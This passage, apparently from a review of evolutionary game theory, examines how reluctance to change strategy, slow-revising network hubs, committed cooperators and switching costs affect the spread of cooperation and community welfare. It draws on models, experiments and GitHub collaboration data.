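Xiaochen Wang illustrates this with a network of ten players in two stars. Each star has a hub and four leaves, and one leaf of each star is linked to one leaf of the other. The table shows the condition's critical ratios for this network if all players consult all their neighbours and the leaves ignore their own payoff. The last column is for hubs that are just as slow to change but ignore their own payoff when they do revise.

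| Hubs' θ | How often hubs copy a neighbour | Critical b/c | Critical b/c if hubs are only slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | every turn | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 0.5 | half their turns | 3.84 | 2.36 |
| 0.8 | a fifth of their turns | 3.33 | 2.04 |
| 0.95 | a twentieth of their turns | 2.58 | 1.83 |
| close to 1 | almost never | 2.29 | 1.75 |

A moderately reluctant hub is worse for cooperation than one that ignores its own success, but a hub with a θ of 0.95 is better. With that hub, the network supports altruism more easily than if all ten players used the death-birth rule, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues found to be best when all players are alike.

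The last column separates the two effects of a personal weight, which explains the rise and fall. On this network, slowness lowers the threshold throughout, while counting the hub's own payoff raises it. The increase is larger at moderate values of θ, and the reduction is larger at very high values.

The critical ratio also depends on how a fixed average θ is divided among the players. With an average of 0.2, it is about 6.0 if all ten players have the same θ, 5.6 if the hubs have 0 and the leaves 0.25, and 3.7 if the hubs have 0.8 and the leaves 0.05. With an average of 0.4, it is 26 if all players have the same θ, 28 if the hubs have 0, and 6.8 if the hubs have 0.8. Xiaochen Wang reports the same pattern, with the equal division the worst of those compared at an average of 0.2 and the division with the least reluctant hubs the worst at 0.4.

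### Why slow hubs help

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) studied slowness on its own in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*. Their players use the death-birth rule, but each revises its strategy at its own rate. On networks of about 100 players with six neighbours on average, they compared equal rates with rates inversely proportional to a player's number of neighbours. In the second case, a player with twenty neighbours revises a tenth as often as one with two.

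When all players revised their strategies at the same rate, the threshold for cooperation was highest on the scale-free network, which had the largest hubs, and lowest on the square lattice. When hubs revised less often than other players, the order reversed, and the threshold on the scale-free network fell below the average number of neighbours. When hubs revised more often, the scale-free network did even worse than with equal rates.

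Meng and colleagues explain the effect with two stars, in which cooperation usually spreads in four stages. One hub becomes a cooperator, most of its leaves copy it, the other hub starts cooperating, and the remaining leaves follow. A hub that often revises its strategy can copy defection from any of its many neighbours before its leaves have become cooperators. A cooperating hub that rarely revises keeps cooperating long enough for its leaves to follow, and their help then raises its payoff, which makes its neighbours more likely to copy it. When a defecting hub rarely revises, its leaves become defectors too and give it nothing.

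The b/c > d rule depends on a cooperator having one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. Meng and colleagues found that hubs increase this difference when they revise their strategies slowly and reduce it when they revise quickly. From this they derived a rule of thumb that, in large networks with unequal degrees, the b/c threshold falls below the average degree if the player with more neighbours in each linked pair revises less often.

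In the same calculations, the threshold on lattices and random regular networks was close to the average degree for almost any mixture of rates. Meng and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to search for the rates that minimise the threshold, and found that equal rates were not quite the best choice even on a lattice. On networks with hubs, the algorithm lowered the hubs' rates and raised those of players with few neighbours. Giving well-connected people lower rates also reduced the threshold on two real networks of face-to-face contacts, one in an office building and one in a high school.

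This evidence qualifies, in one respect, the result for players who are all alike. On a network with hubs, the average θ does not determine how hard it is for altruism to spread, and a few very reluctant hubs can make it easier. But the benefit comes from how rarely those hubs change strategy. In the two-star example, a hub that is slow to change for any other reason always helps cooperation more than an equally slow hub that weighs its own success. An example with ten players cannot settle this for all networks, but it agrees with the earlier finding that counting one's own payoff is what harms cooperation.

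The benefit also requires hubs to be much more reluctant to change strategy than other players. If they are only somewhat more reluctant, the two-star example suggests that their reluctance hinders altruism.

Reluctance to change can also matter when it influences which links form. Xiaochen Wang simulated networks that grow as newcomers choose whom to link to. Cooperation became easier when newcomers preferred firm players (those with a high θ) and harder when they preferred flexible ones. A preference for well-informed players helped cooperation only if it was mild.

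### When cooperators are firmer than defectors

So far a player's θ has belonged to the person and stayed the same when the strategy changed. It may instead depend on the strategy. Xiaochen Wang suggests that cooperators may stick to their strategy out of conscience, or that defectors may stick to theirs because they think it shrewder. Let θ_C be the personal weight of anyone who is currently cooperating and θ_D that of anyone currently defecting. Under weak selection, the condition for cooperation is then simply

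θ_C > θ_D.

The benefit, the cost and the network no longer appear because the difference in firmness has an effect even when payoffs have none. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, either may copy the other. If θ_C is 0.21 and θ_D is 0.20, a cooperator who revises copies a random neighbour 79% of the time, and a defector who revises does so 80% of the time. On a regular network of 100 players with δ = 0, this small bias gives a lone cooperator a 1.75% chance of taking over and a lone defector a 0.50% chance. Payoffs made a much smaller difference in the earlier death-birth example, where the chances were 1.10% and 0.90%.

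Larger differences between θ_C and θ_D make the two strategies' chances of taking over very unequal. If θ_C is 0.5 and θ_D is 0.4, a lone cooperator takes over in about one run in six, and a lone defector in about one run in 400 million.

Any strategy that people abandon less often than its rival tends to spread, whether it helps others, harms them or does neither. The same mathematics favours defection if defectors are more reluctant to change, as they were in the experiments by Traulsen and colleagues and by van den Berg and colleagues. Xiaochen Wang's claim that morality may work through this reluctance therefore needs evidence that cooperators outside the laboratory are more reluctant to change than defectors.

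The number of neighbours that players consult works differently. If cooperators and defectors have the same θ, swapping the numbers of neighbours they consult leaves the threshold unchanged. Consulting more neighbours makes cooperation easier to the same extent whether cooperators or defectors do it.

### Cooperators who never switch

Researchers have also studied committed cooperators, sometimes called zealots, who never change strategy. Players who copy them adopt their cooperation but not their commitment, so they can always return to defection.

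Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, added committed cooperators to a very large well-mixed population. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and everyone else earns nothing. All the ordinary players eventually cooperate if

T ≤ 1 + y/w,

where y is the number of committed cooperators per ordinary player and w is the strength of selection, from 0 to 1. Suppose that T is 1.5. When w is 0.1, one committed cooperator for every 20 ordinary players is enough. When w is 1, it takes one for every two. The effect depends on people often copying others without regard to payoff, because committed cooperators do not make cooperation pay better than defection.

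Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma in a well-mixed population of 10,000 players who compared payoffs in pairs. Under strong selection, committed cooperators had little influence on the others. On Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 players, which have large hubs, cooperation increased noticeably only when more than about a quarter of the players were committed. Cardillo and Masuda chose the committed players at random, and the result for these networks changed when they averaged each player's payoffs across games instead of adding them up.

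Adding committed cooperators can even reduce cooperation among everyone else. This happened under strong selection in a hawk-dove game, where the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Defectors did well by exploiting the committed cooperators.

The position of committed players in a network may matter more than their number. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, reports that persistent cooperators have stronger effects in simulations when they hold central positions on networks with hubs. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) models a population that settled into separate camps of cooperators and defectors. Committing the 15 most central players to cooperation led everyone to cooperate, but this would have had no effect if those players had not also voiced opinions in favour of cooperation.

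Committed cooperators had a modest effect in experiments with people. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed computer-controlled players who always contributed everything on 24-player networks, where each player had five neighbours. People next to one of these players contributed more than people in groups without them, but people next to two contributed less than people next to one, which Suri and Watts interpret as free riding. Players two steps away contributed slightly less than those in the same positions in all-human games, so the increase did not spread beyond direct neighbours.

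Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, connected each of 16 people to a computer program that always cooperated. In all-human groups, cooperation fell from about 65% to 36% over 30 rounds, and adding the programs made little difference to this decline. Programs that instead offered people the chance to cut links with defectors raised cooperation from about 60% to 79%. The always-cooperating programs had only one link each, so the experiment did not test a firm cooperator with many contacts.

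*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played ten-round games with randomly assigned partners on 20 weekdays. About 40% of them kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, although they earned less than the others from the second day on. The other players defected earlier in the game as the days passed, but this trend stopped after about a week. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the resilient minority, since a selfish player gains from cooperating for most of a game if the partner is likely to do the same. The resilient players kept to their rule, but under it they stopped cooperating with anyone who defected, which neither a committed cooperator nor a player with a high θ would necessarily do.

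### Evidence from GitHub

Xiaochen Wang tested the prediction about hubs with data from GitHub, where programmers store code and work on one another's projects. The network had 464,853 developers and almost 2 million links, based on collaboration in the week before 12 February 2025. The hubs were the 5% of developers with the most links, 23,243 people.

Each developer's θ is measured as the average of two numbers from that week. The first is how consistently the developer behaved across projects with different owners, and the second is how often they rejected changes that outsiders proposed to projects they were in charge of. The number of neighbours consulted, s, is the number of direct collaborators whose work the developer bookmarked or reviewed on 12 February. Cooperation means work done that day on other people's projects.

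The table shows the average cooperation rate among the hubs' direct collaborators.

| | Less firm hubs (low θ) | Firmer hubs (high θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Hub consulted no collaborator that day | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Hub consulted at least one | 0.444 | 0.544 |

As the model predicts, cooperation around hubs fell and then rose as the hubs' θ increased. In these raw averages, cooperation differs more with consulting others than with firmness.

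The regressions, which compared hubs linked to the same project owner and adjusted for their number of links and recent activity, reversed the order. Firmness still predicted a more cooperative neighbourhood, but the number of links and consulting others did not reliably do so. When Xiaochen Wang allowed three days for consulting instead of one, the association with firmness was still large and the association with consulting was still imprecisely estimated.

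The data are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it. They are observational, and *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* explains why such data rarely separate influence from people's tendency to link with others like themselves. Developers who contribute a lot may seek out established projects with strict maintainers, in which case the firm hub's neighbours were already cooperative when they joined. The data also cover only a single day, which is too short to show much about how strategies pass from person to person over many revisions.

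The measure of firmness is the more serious problem. In the model, θ concerns a player's own payoff, and nobody measured the developers' payoffs. Rejecting outsiders' changes may instead reflect high standards, or a popular project that attracts more proposals than it can use. A popular project also tends to have collaborators who work on other people's code, because working on that project counts as cooperation. Comparing hubs linked to the same owner removes only part of this overlap. Some of the work may also be paid, in which case it is not altruism in the sense of the donation game.

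A better test would follow projects that pass from one maintainer to another. If firm hubs sustain cooperation, a project's collaborators should contribute less to other people's projects after a more changeable maintainer replaces a firm one.

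## What reluctance to change costs the community

In discussing their result on status-quo bias, Wang, Zhou and colleagues write that, for the emergence of cooperation, clinging to one's present behaviour is "not necessarily conducive to the well-being of the community". The critical ratio alone is not enough to judge this broad claim, because a community above that ratio can still spend nearly half its time without any altruism, or change so slowly that the ratio hardly matters.

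### Welfare as total payoff

The simplest measure of a community's well-being is its welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs. In the donation game on a regular network, each cooperator loses c and gives its neighbours b between them, so it adds b − c to welfare wherever it is on the network. If a share p of the players cooperate, the average payoff is p(b − c). With b = 8 and c = 1, players earn 7 each if everyone cooperates, 3.5 on average if half do, and nothing if nobody does. In a public goods game, a contribution of c grows to rc, so it adds (r − 1)c to welfare.

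More cooperation does not always raise total welfare when players have different numbers of neighbours. Take a star with ten leaves, and average each player's payoff over its games. If the hub cooperates, it loses 1 and each leaf gains 8, so total welfare rises by 79. If a leaf cooperates, it loses 1 and the hub gains a tenth of 8, so total welfare falls by 0.2. If payoffs are summed instead of averaged, each act of help adds 7, whoever gives it. Total welfare also doesn't measure how evenly the helping is shared. A community in which half the players support the other half can have the same welfare as one in which everyone helps half the time.

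### Welfare in the long run

We can estimate welfare from fixation probabilities by assuming that players occasionally try the other strategy at random. If they do so rarely enough, each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the community spends almost all its time in full cooperation or full defection. Fudenberg and Imhof showed this in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (2004) for a broad class of copying rules.

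Each cooperator who appears in a community of defectors has a chance ρC of taking over, so the average period of full defection is proportional to 1/ρC. Periods of full cooperation are proportional to 1/ρD, where ρD is a lone defector's chance of taking over. If both strategies appear equally often, the share of time in full cooperation is

ρC / (ρC + ρD),

and the long-run average payoff is b − c times this share.

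The table applies this to 100 players who each have six neighbours and consult all of them, with b = 8, c = 1 and δ = 0.01.

| Personal weight (θ) | ρC | ρD | Time in full cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own success ignored) | 1.10% | 0.90% | 54.8% | 3.84 |
| 1/7 (same weight as each neighbour) | 0.93% | 1.07% | 46.5% | 3.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.80% | 1.20% | 40.3% | 2.82 |
| Any, if payoffs have no influence | 1.00% | 1.00% | 50.0% | 3.50 |

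Altruism does best here when players ignore their own success, but even then they earn only 3.84 of a possible 7. That is 0.34 more than they would earn if payoffs had no influence on copying. Giving one's own success the same weight as each neighbour's lowers the average payoff by 0.58 per round.

The average payoff falls only slightly when b drops just below the critical ratio of 6.68, where the community cooperates exactly half the time and earns 2.84. When players ignore their own success, raising b from 8 to 10 increases the average payoff from 3.84 to 5.60. About 60% of that increase comes from each act of help being worth more, and the rest from more time in full cooperation.

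The gain from copying is small because selection is weak. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) gives a general formula for the time a population spends with each of several strategies. For two strategies it becomes

1/2 + (N/4)(ρC − ρD).

The first term is the share if payoffs have no influence, and the second is proportional to δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore lowers the gain from ignoring one's own success from 0.34 to 0.034.

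This approximation works only while the second term is small, which depends on the population size as well as on δ. With 1,000 players, the same game and δ = 0.01, the formula no longer applies, because it gives full cooperation 130% of the time. The gain from copying successful neighbours is not small in that case. It is also not small whenever a lone cooperator is much more likely to take over than a lone defector. If the cooperator is ten times as likely to do so, the community cooperates 91% of the time.

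### How inertia delays change

The long-run average does not measure how long each change takes. When payoffs hardly matter, a player with a personal weight of θ keeps its strategy on a fraction θ of its turns, so change takes 1/(1 − θ) times as long. It takes twice as long when θ is 0.5 and ten times as long when θ is 0.9. The meeting times in the formulas of Wang, Zhou and colleagues lengthen by the same factor.

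A well-mixed population of N = 100 players illustrates the effect of such a delay. If payoffs have no influence and players always copy someone else, cooperation that spreads from one player to everyone takes (N − 1)² = 9,801 revisions on average, or 98 rounds if each player gets an average of one turn per round. The population spends an average of 99 revisions at each number of cooperators from 1 to 99, so during the takeover half the players cooperate on average and the average payoff is 3.5.

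Over the 98 rounds, each player earns 98 × 3.5 = 343 less than if everyone had switched to cooperation immediately. With θ at 0.9, the takeover lasts 980 rounds and the loss is 3,430. Inertia therefore adds about 3,100 to each player's loss as a selfish community becomes altruistic.

The same inertia benefits a cooperative community that is losing its altruism. Players earn an average of 3.5 per round until the last cooperator disappears, so extending the decline from 98 rounds to 980 gives each player about 3,100 more. Over a very long history, this benefit and the harm from inertia cancel out, because a community has to lose its altruism before it can become altruistic again. The delay matters when a community has a particular starting point and a limited future.

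The long waits between takeovers can matter far more than the takeovers themselves. Consider the network with six neighbours each, where a player tries a new strategy once every 1,000 rounds. If players ignore their own success, full defection lasts about 91,000 rounds on average and full cooperation about 111,000. If they give their own success a weight of θ = 0.25, the averages are about 124,000 and 84,000. This weight makes each takeover only a third longer, which is trivial on this scale. The weight reduces welfare by making altruism slower to start and quicker to end.

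If everyone has the same fixed chance of not revising their strategy, takeovers take longer but are just as likely. Even if everyone skips nine turns in ten, a community whose members ignore their own success when they do revise still cooperates 54.8% of the time and earns 3.84 on average. For the same reason, fixation probabilities do not change when Allen and colleagues let players revise at random moments in continuous time instead of in separate steps.

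Very slow change also makes it harder to meet an assumption of the long-run calculation, that new strategies are rare enough for one takeover to finish before the next new strategy appears. If change is ten times slower, new strategies must be ten times rarer. At the extreme, as Wang and Szolnoki note, evolution is "practically blocked". With their inertia parameter τ at 10, a player on a square grid would copy a neighbour about once in 5,500 turns. The community may then never reach the long-run outcome that the critical ratio describes, and its welfare depends almost entirely on its initial state.

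### When more cooperation lowers welfare

In the donation game on a regular network, more cooperation always means more welfare, because the only cost is c and each act of help produces a benefit greater than c. But many ways of encouraging cooperation add other costs. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) compared rewards and punishments after subtracting these costs.

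The model has a well-mixed population of 50 players who revise their strategies by pairwise comparison and occasionally pick a strategy at random. The game is equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Besides ordinary cooperators and defectors, some players cooperate and then give up 1 unit of payoff to punish a partner who defected. In a second version, they give up 1 unit to reward a partner who cooperated.

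In most cases punishment produced more cooperation than reward, especially when selection was weak and each unit spent on punishment had a large effect. But reward usually led to higher welfare, and welfare typically fell as punishment became more effective.

The payoffs of a single pair explain much of this. Suppose each unit spent on punishment or reward changes the partner's payoff by 3. Without punishment, a cooperator and a defector earn −1 and 2, a total of 1. If the cooperator punishes, they earn −2 and −1, a total of −3, which is worse than the zero earned by two defectors. Two cooperators who reward each other earn 3 each, compared with 1 each without rewards.

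The comparison is therefore biased towards reward. A reward that costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient is a second donation game, so it increases welfare even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Punishment raises welfare only if it prevents enough defection to make up for the payoffs it destroys. Rewards would have a smaller advantage if they only transferred money between players.

Han and colleagues also studied an outside institution that pays for the incentives. Equally efficient rewards and punishments produced the same amount of cooperation, but welfare was positive over a much wider range of conditions with rewards. Larger incentives did not always raise welfare. When each unit spent on rewards gave the recipient only 0.7, welfare was highest with rewards worth about 1.2, and only about half the players cooperated. When each unit spent on punishment took 3 from a defector, welfare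 was highest with a penalty of about 1.6, and about 80% cooperated. Larger penalties raised cooperation further but lowered welfare.

None of these models includes inertia, but a switching cost must be counted in the same way. In the takeover described above, the 100 players change strategy 3,333 times, or about 33 times each, although one change each would have been enough. If each change uses up 1.5, each player loses 50 to switching, on top of the 343 lost through the delay. Uniform inertia would only spread these changes over more rounds. Reluctance that comes purely from habit uses up nothing directly, so the community loses only what people miss by not changing.

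### Stuck with the worse of two arrangements

A switching cost can also keep a whole community in an arrangement that is worse for everybody. *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) studies this in a coordination game, where people do best by matching one another. Everyone starts with an old practice, and a better one is available. The table shows what the row player earns in the paper's example.

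| | Other player keeps the old practice | Other player adopts the new one |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the old practice** | 6 | 1 |
| **Adopt the new practice** | 2 | 7 |

If everybody switched, they would each earn 7 instead of 6. But someone who switches alone earns 2, so nobody wants to go first. The new practice becomes the better choice once more than 40% of the others have adopted it. If switching reduces a person's payoff by 1.5, that share rises to 55%. A community where half the people have switched would then fall back to the old practice instead of finishing the transition, as it would have without the reduction.

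Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues compare two remedies, a tax on the old practice and a ban on it. A tax of 0.5 lowers the required share to 50%. Their players choose with some randomness, so a few keep the old practice under any finite tax, whereas a ban makes everyone switch. The researchers therefore conclude that a ban gives higher welfare than any tax.

But their measure of welfare leaves out the switching cost. If a ban forces people to switch at a cost of 1.5, they earn 5.5 in the first round, less than the 6 they had before. They are better off from the second round on if the cost occurs only once, but never if it recurs whenever they depart from the old default. A ban is a good remedy here only if the cost is temporary and the new practice lasts.

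Their numerical illustration is also unreliable. It gives an average payoff of 6.25 when half the people have switched, but the payoffs in the table give 4.0, because half of all meetings are then between people with different practices, who earn 1 and 2. A partial transition is therefore much worse than none. The illustration also gives a single outcome without a tax, with 78% keeping the old practice, but their equation has two stable outcomes. Either about 1% or more than 99% keep it, depending on where the community starts. The 40% and 55% thresholds are unaffected because they follow directly from the payoffs.

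*Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, also covers people deciding whether to adopt a reform. If the decision has to be unanimous, one spiteful person can block a reform that would benefit everyone, including that person. Suppose each of five committee members would gain 1, and one of them counts every unit gained by another member as a loss of 0.3. The reform is worth 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2 to that member, who therefore votes against it. Majority voting could overcome this. Unlike a switching cost, spite would remain an obstacle even if changing were free.

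### How this differs from altruism

The coordination game supports the claim that resistance to change can harm a community, but it is a poor model of altruism. In that game, once enough people have adopted the better practice, each of them gains by keeping it. In the donation game, a player earns more by defecting however many others cooperate. A switching cost therefore doesn't explain why a selfish community fails to become altruistic, since defecting would still earn each player more without it.

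A switching cost can have opposite effects on welfare in the two games. In the donation game with c = 1, a cooperator choosing the best move for the next round would save 1 by defecting. A switching cost of 1.5 prevents this, so the same cost that traps people in the old practice preserves altruism here. It protects cooperators only if they look just one round ahead, because it arises only once while the saving from defecting grows with each round.

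Players who copy others are harder to keep from switching. In a community of cooperators with six neighbours each, b = 8 and c = 1, a lone defector earns 8, while each of its neighbours earns 8 × 5/6 − 1, or about 5.67. The gap is 2.33, so a neighbour who compares the two payoffs without noise would still switch at a switching cost of 1.5. The switching cost would have to exceed the gap, c + b/d, to stop defection from spreading.

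Inertia can also help a community escape the worse arrangement in a coordination game. Norman studies players who choose their best response to what the population is doing now, but occasionally make a mistake and choose at random. With 100 players and the payoffs in the table, about 40 would have to adopt the new practice by mistake at the same time before others followed. If fewer did, they would switch back.

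Now suppose that any change of practice, including a change back, carries a switching cost of 1.5. When between 25% and 55% of the players use the new practice, nobody gains enough from switching to cover this cost. About 25 simultaneous mistakes bring the population into this range. Further mistakes can then add up one at a time until more than 55% have switched and everyone else follows. Norman proved that in a class of games that includes pure coordination games, switching costs never increase the order of magnitude of the waiting time as mistakes become rare, and reduce it if they are large enough.

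The community can also be worse off at the new resting points. In this example, the average payoff between 25% and 55% adoption is only 4.0 to 4.4, lower than when everyone uses the same practice, whichever one it is. In *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia*, Norman found such resting points in the short to medium run, but the same long-run outcome as without inertia. A community might therefore reach the better practice sooner but spend part of the time in a mixture that is worse than where it began. Because 25 simultaneous mistakes are still needed, the wait would also be extremely long in a group of this size unless mistakes were common.

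### The case for the status quo

One defence of reluctance is that it filters out errors. At the rate of random switching that Traulsen and colleagues measured, five neighbouring cooperators had a 19% chance of all cooperating in the next round. If reluctance halved that rate, the chance would rise to 47%.

But inertia that blocks all switches equally also blocks the accidental ones that help. If people switched to defection 28% of the time and to cooperation 25% of the time, as those students did among like-minded neighbours, about 47% would cooperate in the long run, and halving both rates would leave that figure unchanged. Inertia would make clusters of cooperators last longer without making them more common. It raises welfare only if longer-lasting clusters then help cooperation spread, or if payoffs influence copying strongly enough for inertia to block a larger share of mistaken switches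 than of sensible ones.

The stronger defence of reluctance to change is that many existing arrangements work well. In the donation game, no change of strategy can increase welfare in a community where everyone already cooperates, and slower change keeps losses small. This justifies changing strategy slowly, but not weighing one's own success when deciding whether to change, because that makes cooperators next to defectors more likely to give up cooperating.

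Slowness to change strategy is most useful in the people whom others copy. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) made hubs even slower, with revision rates that fell with the square, cube and fourth power of the number of neighbours. The advantage of scale-free networks over more equal ones grew further. For a given benefit and cost, a lower critical ratio means more time in full cooperation, so slow hubs can raise long-run welfare, which uniform slowness cannot do. But in the short run, a slow hub that defects delays improvement.

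Weighing one's own success can also increase welfare in group projects where contributors get back at least what they put in, on the networks with very little clustering described earlier. With 100 players, 30 neighbours each, no clustering and contributions multiplied by 60, selection favours defection when players ignore their own success, but it favours cooperation when θ is 0.5. Each unit contributed adds 59 to welfare.
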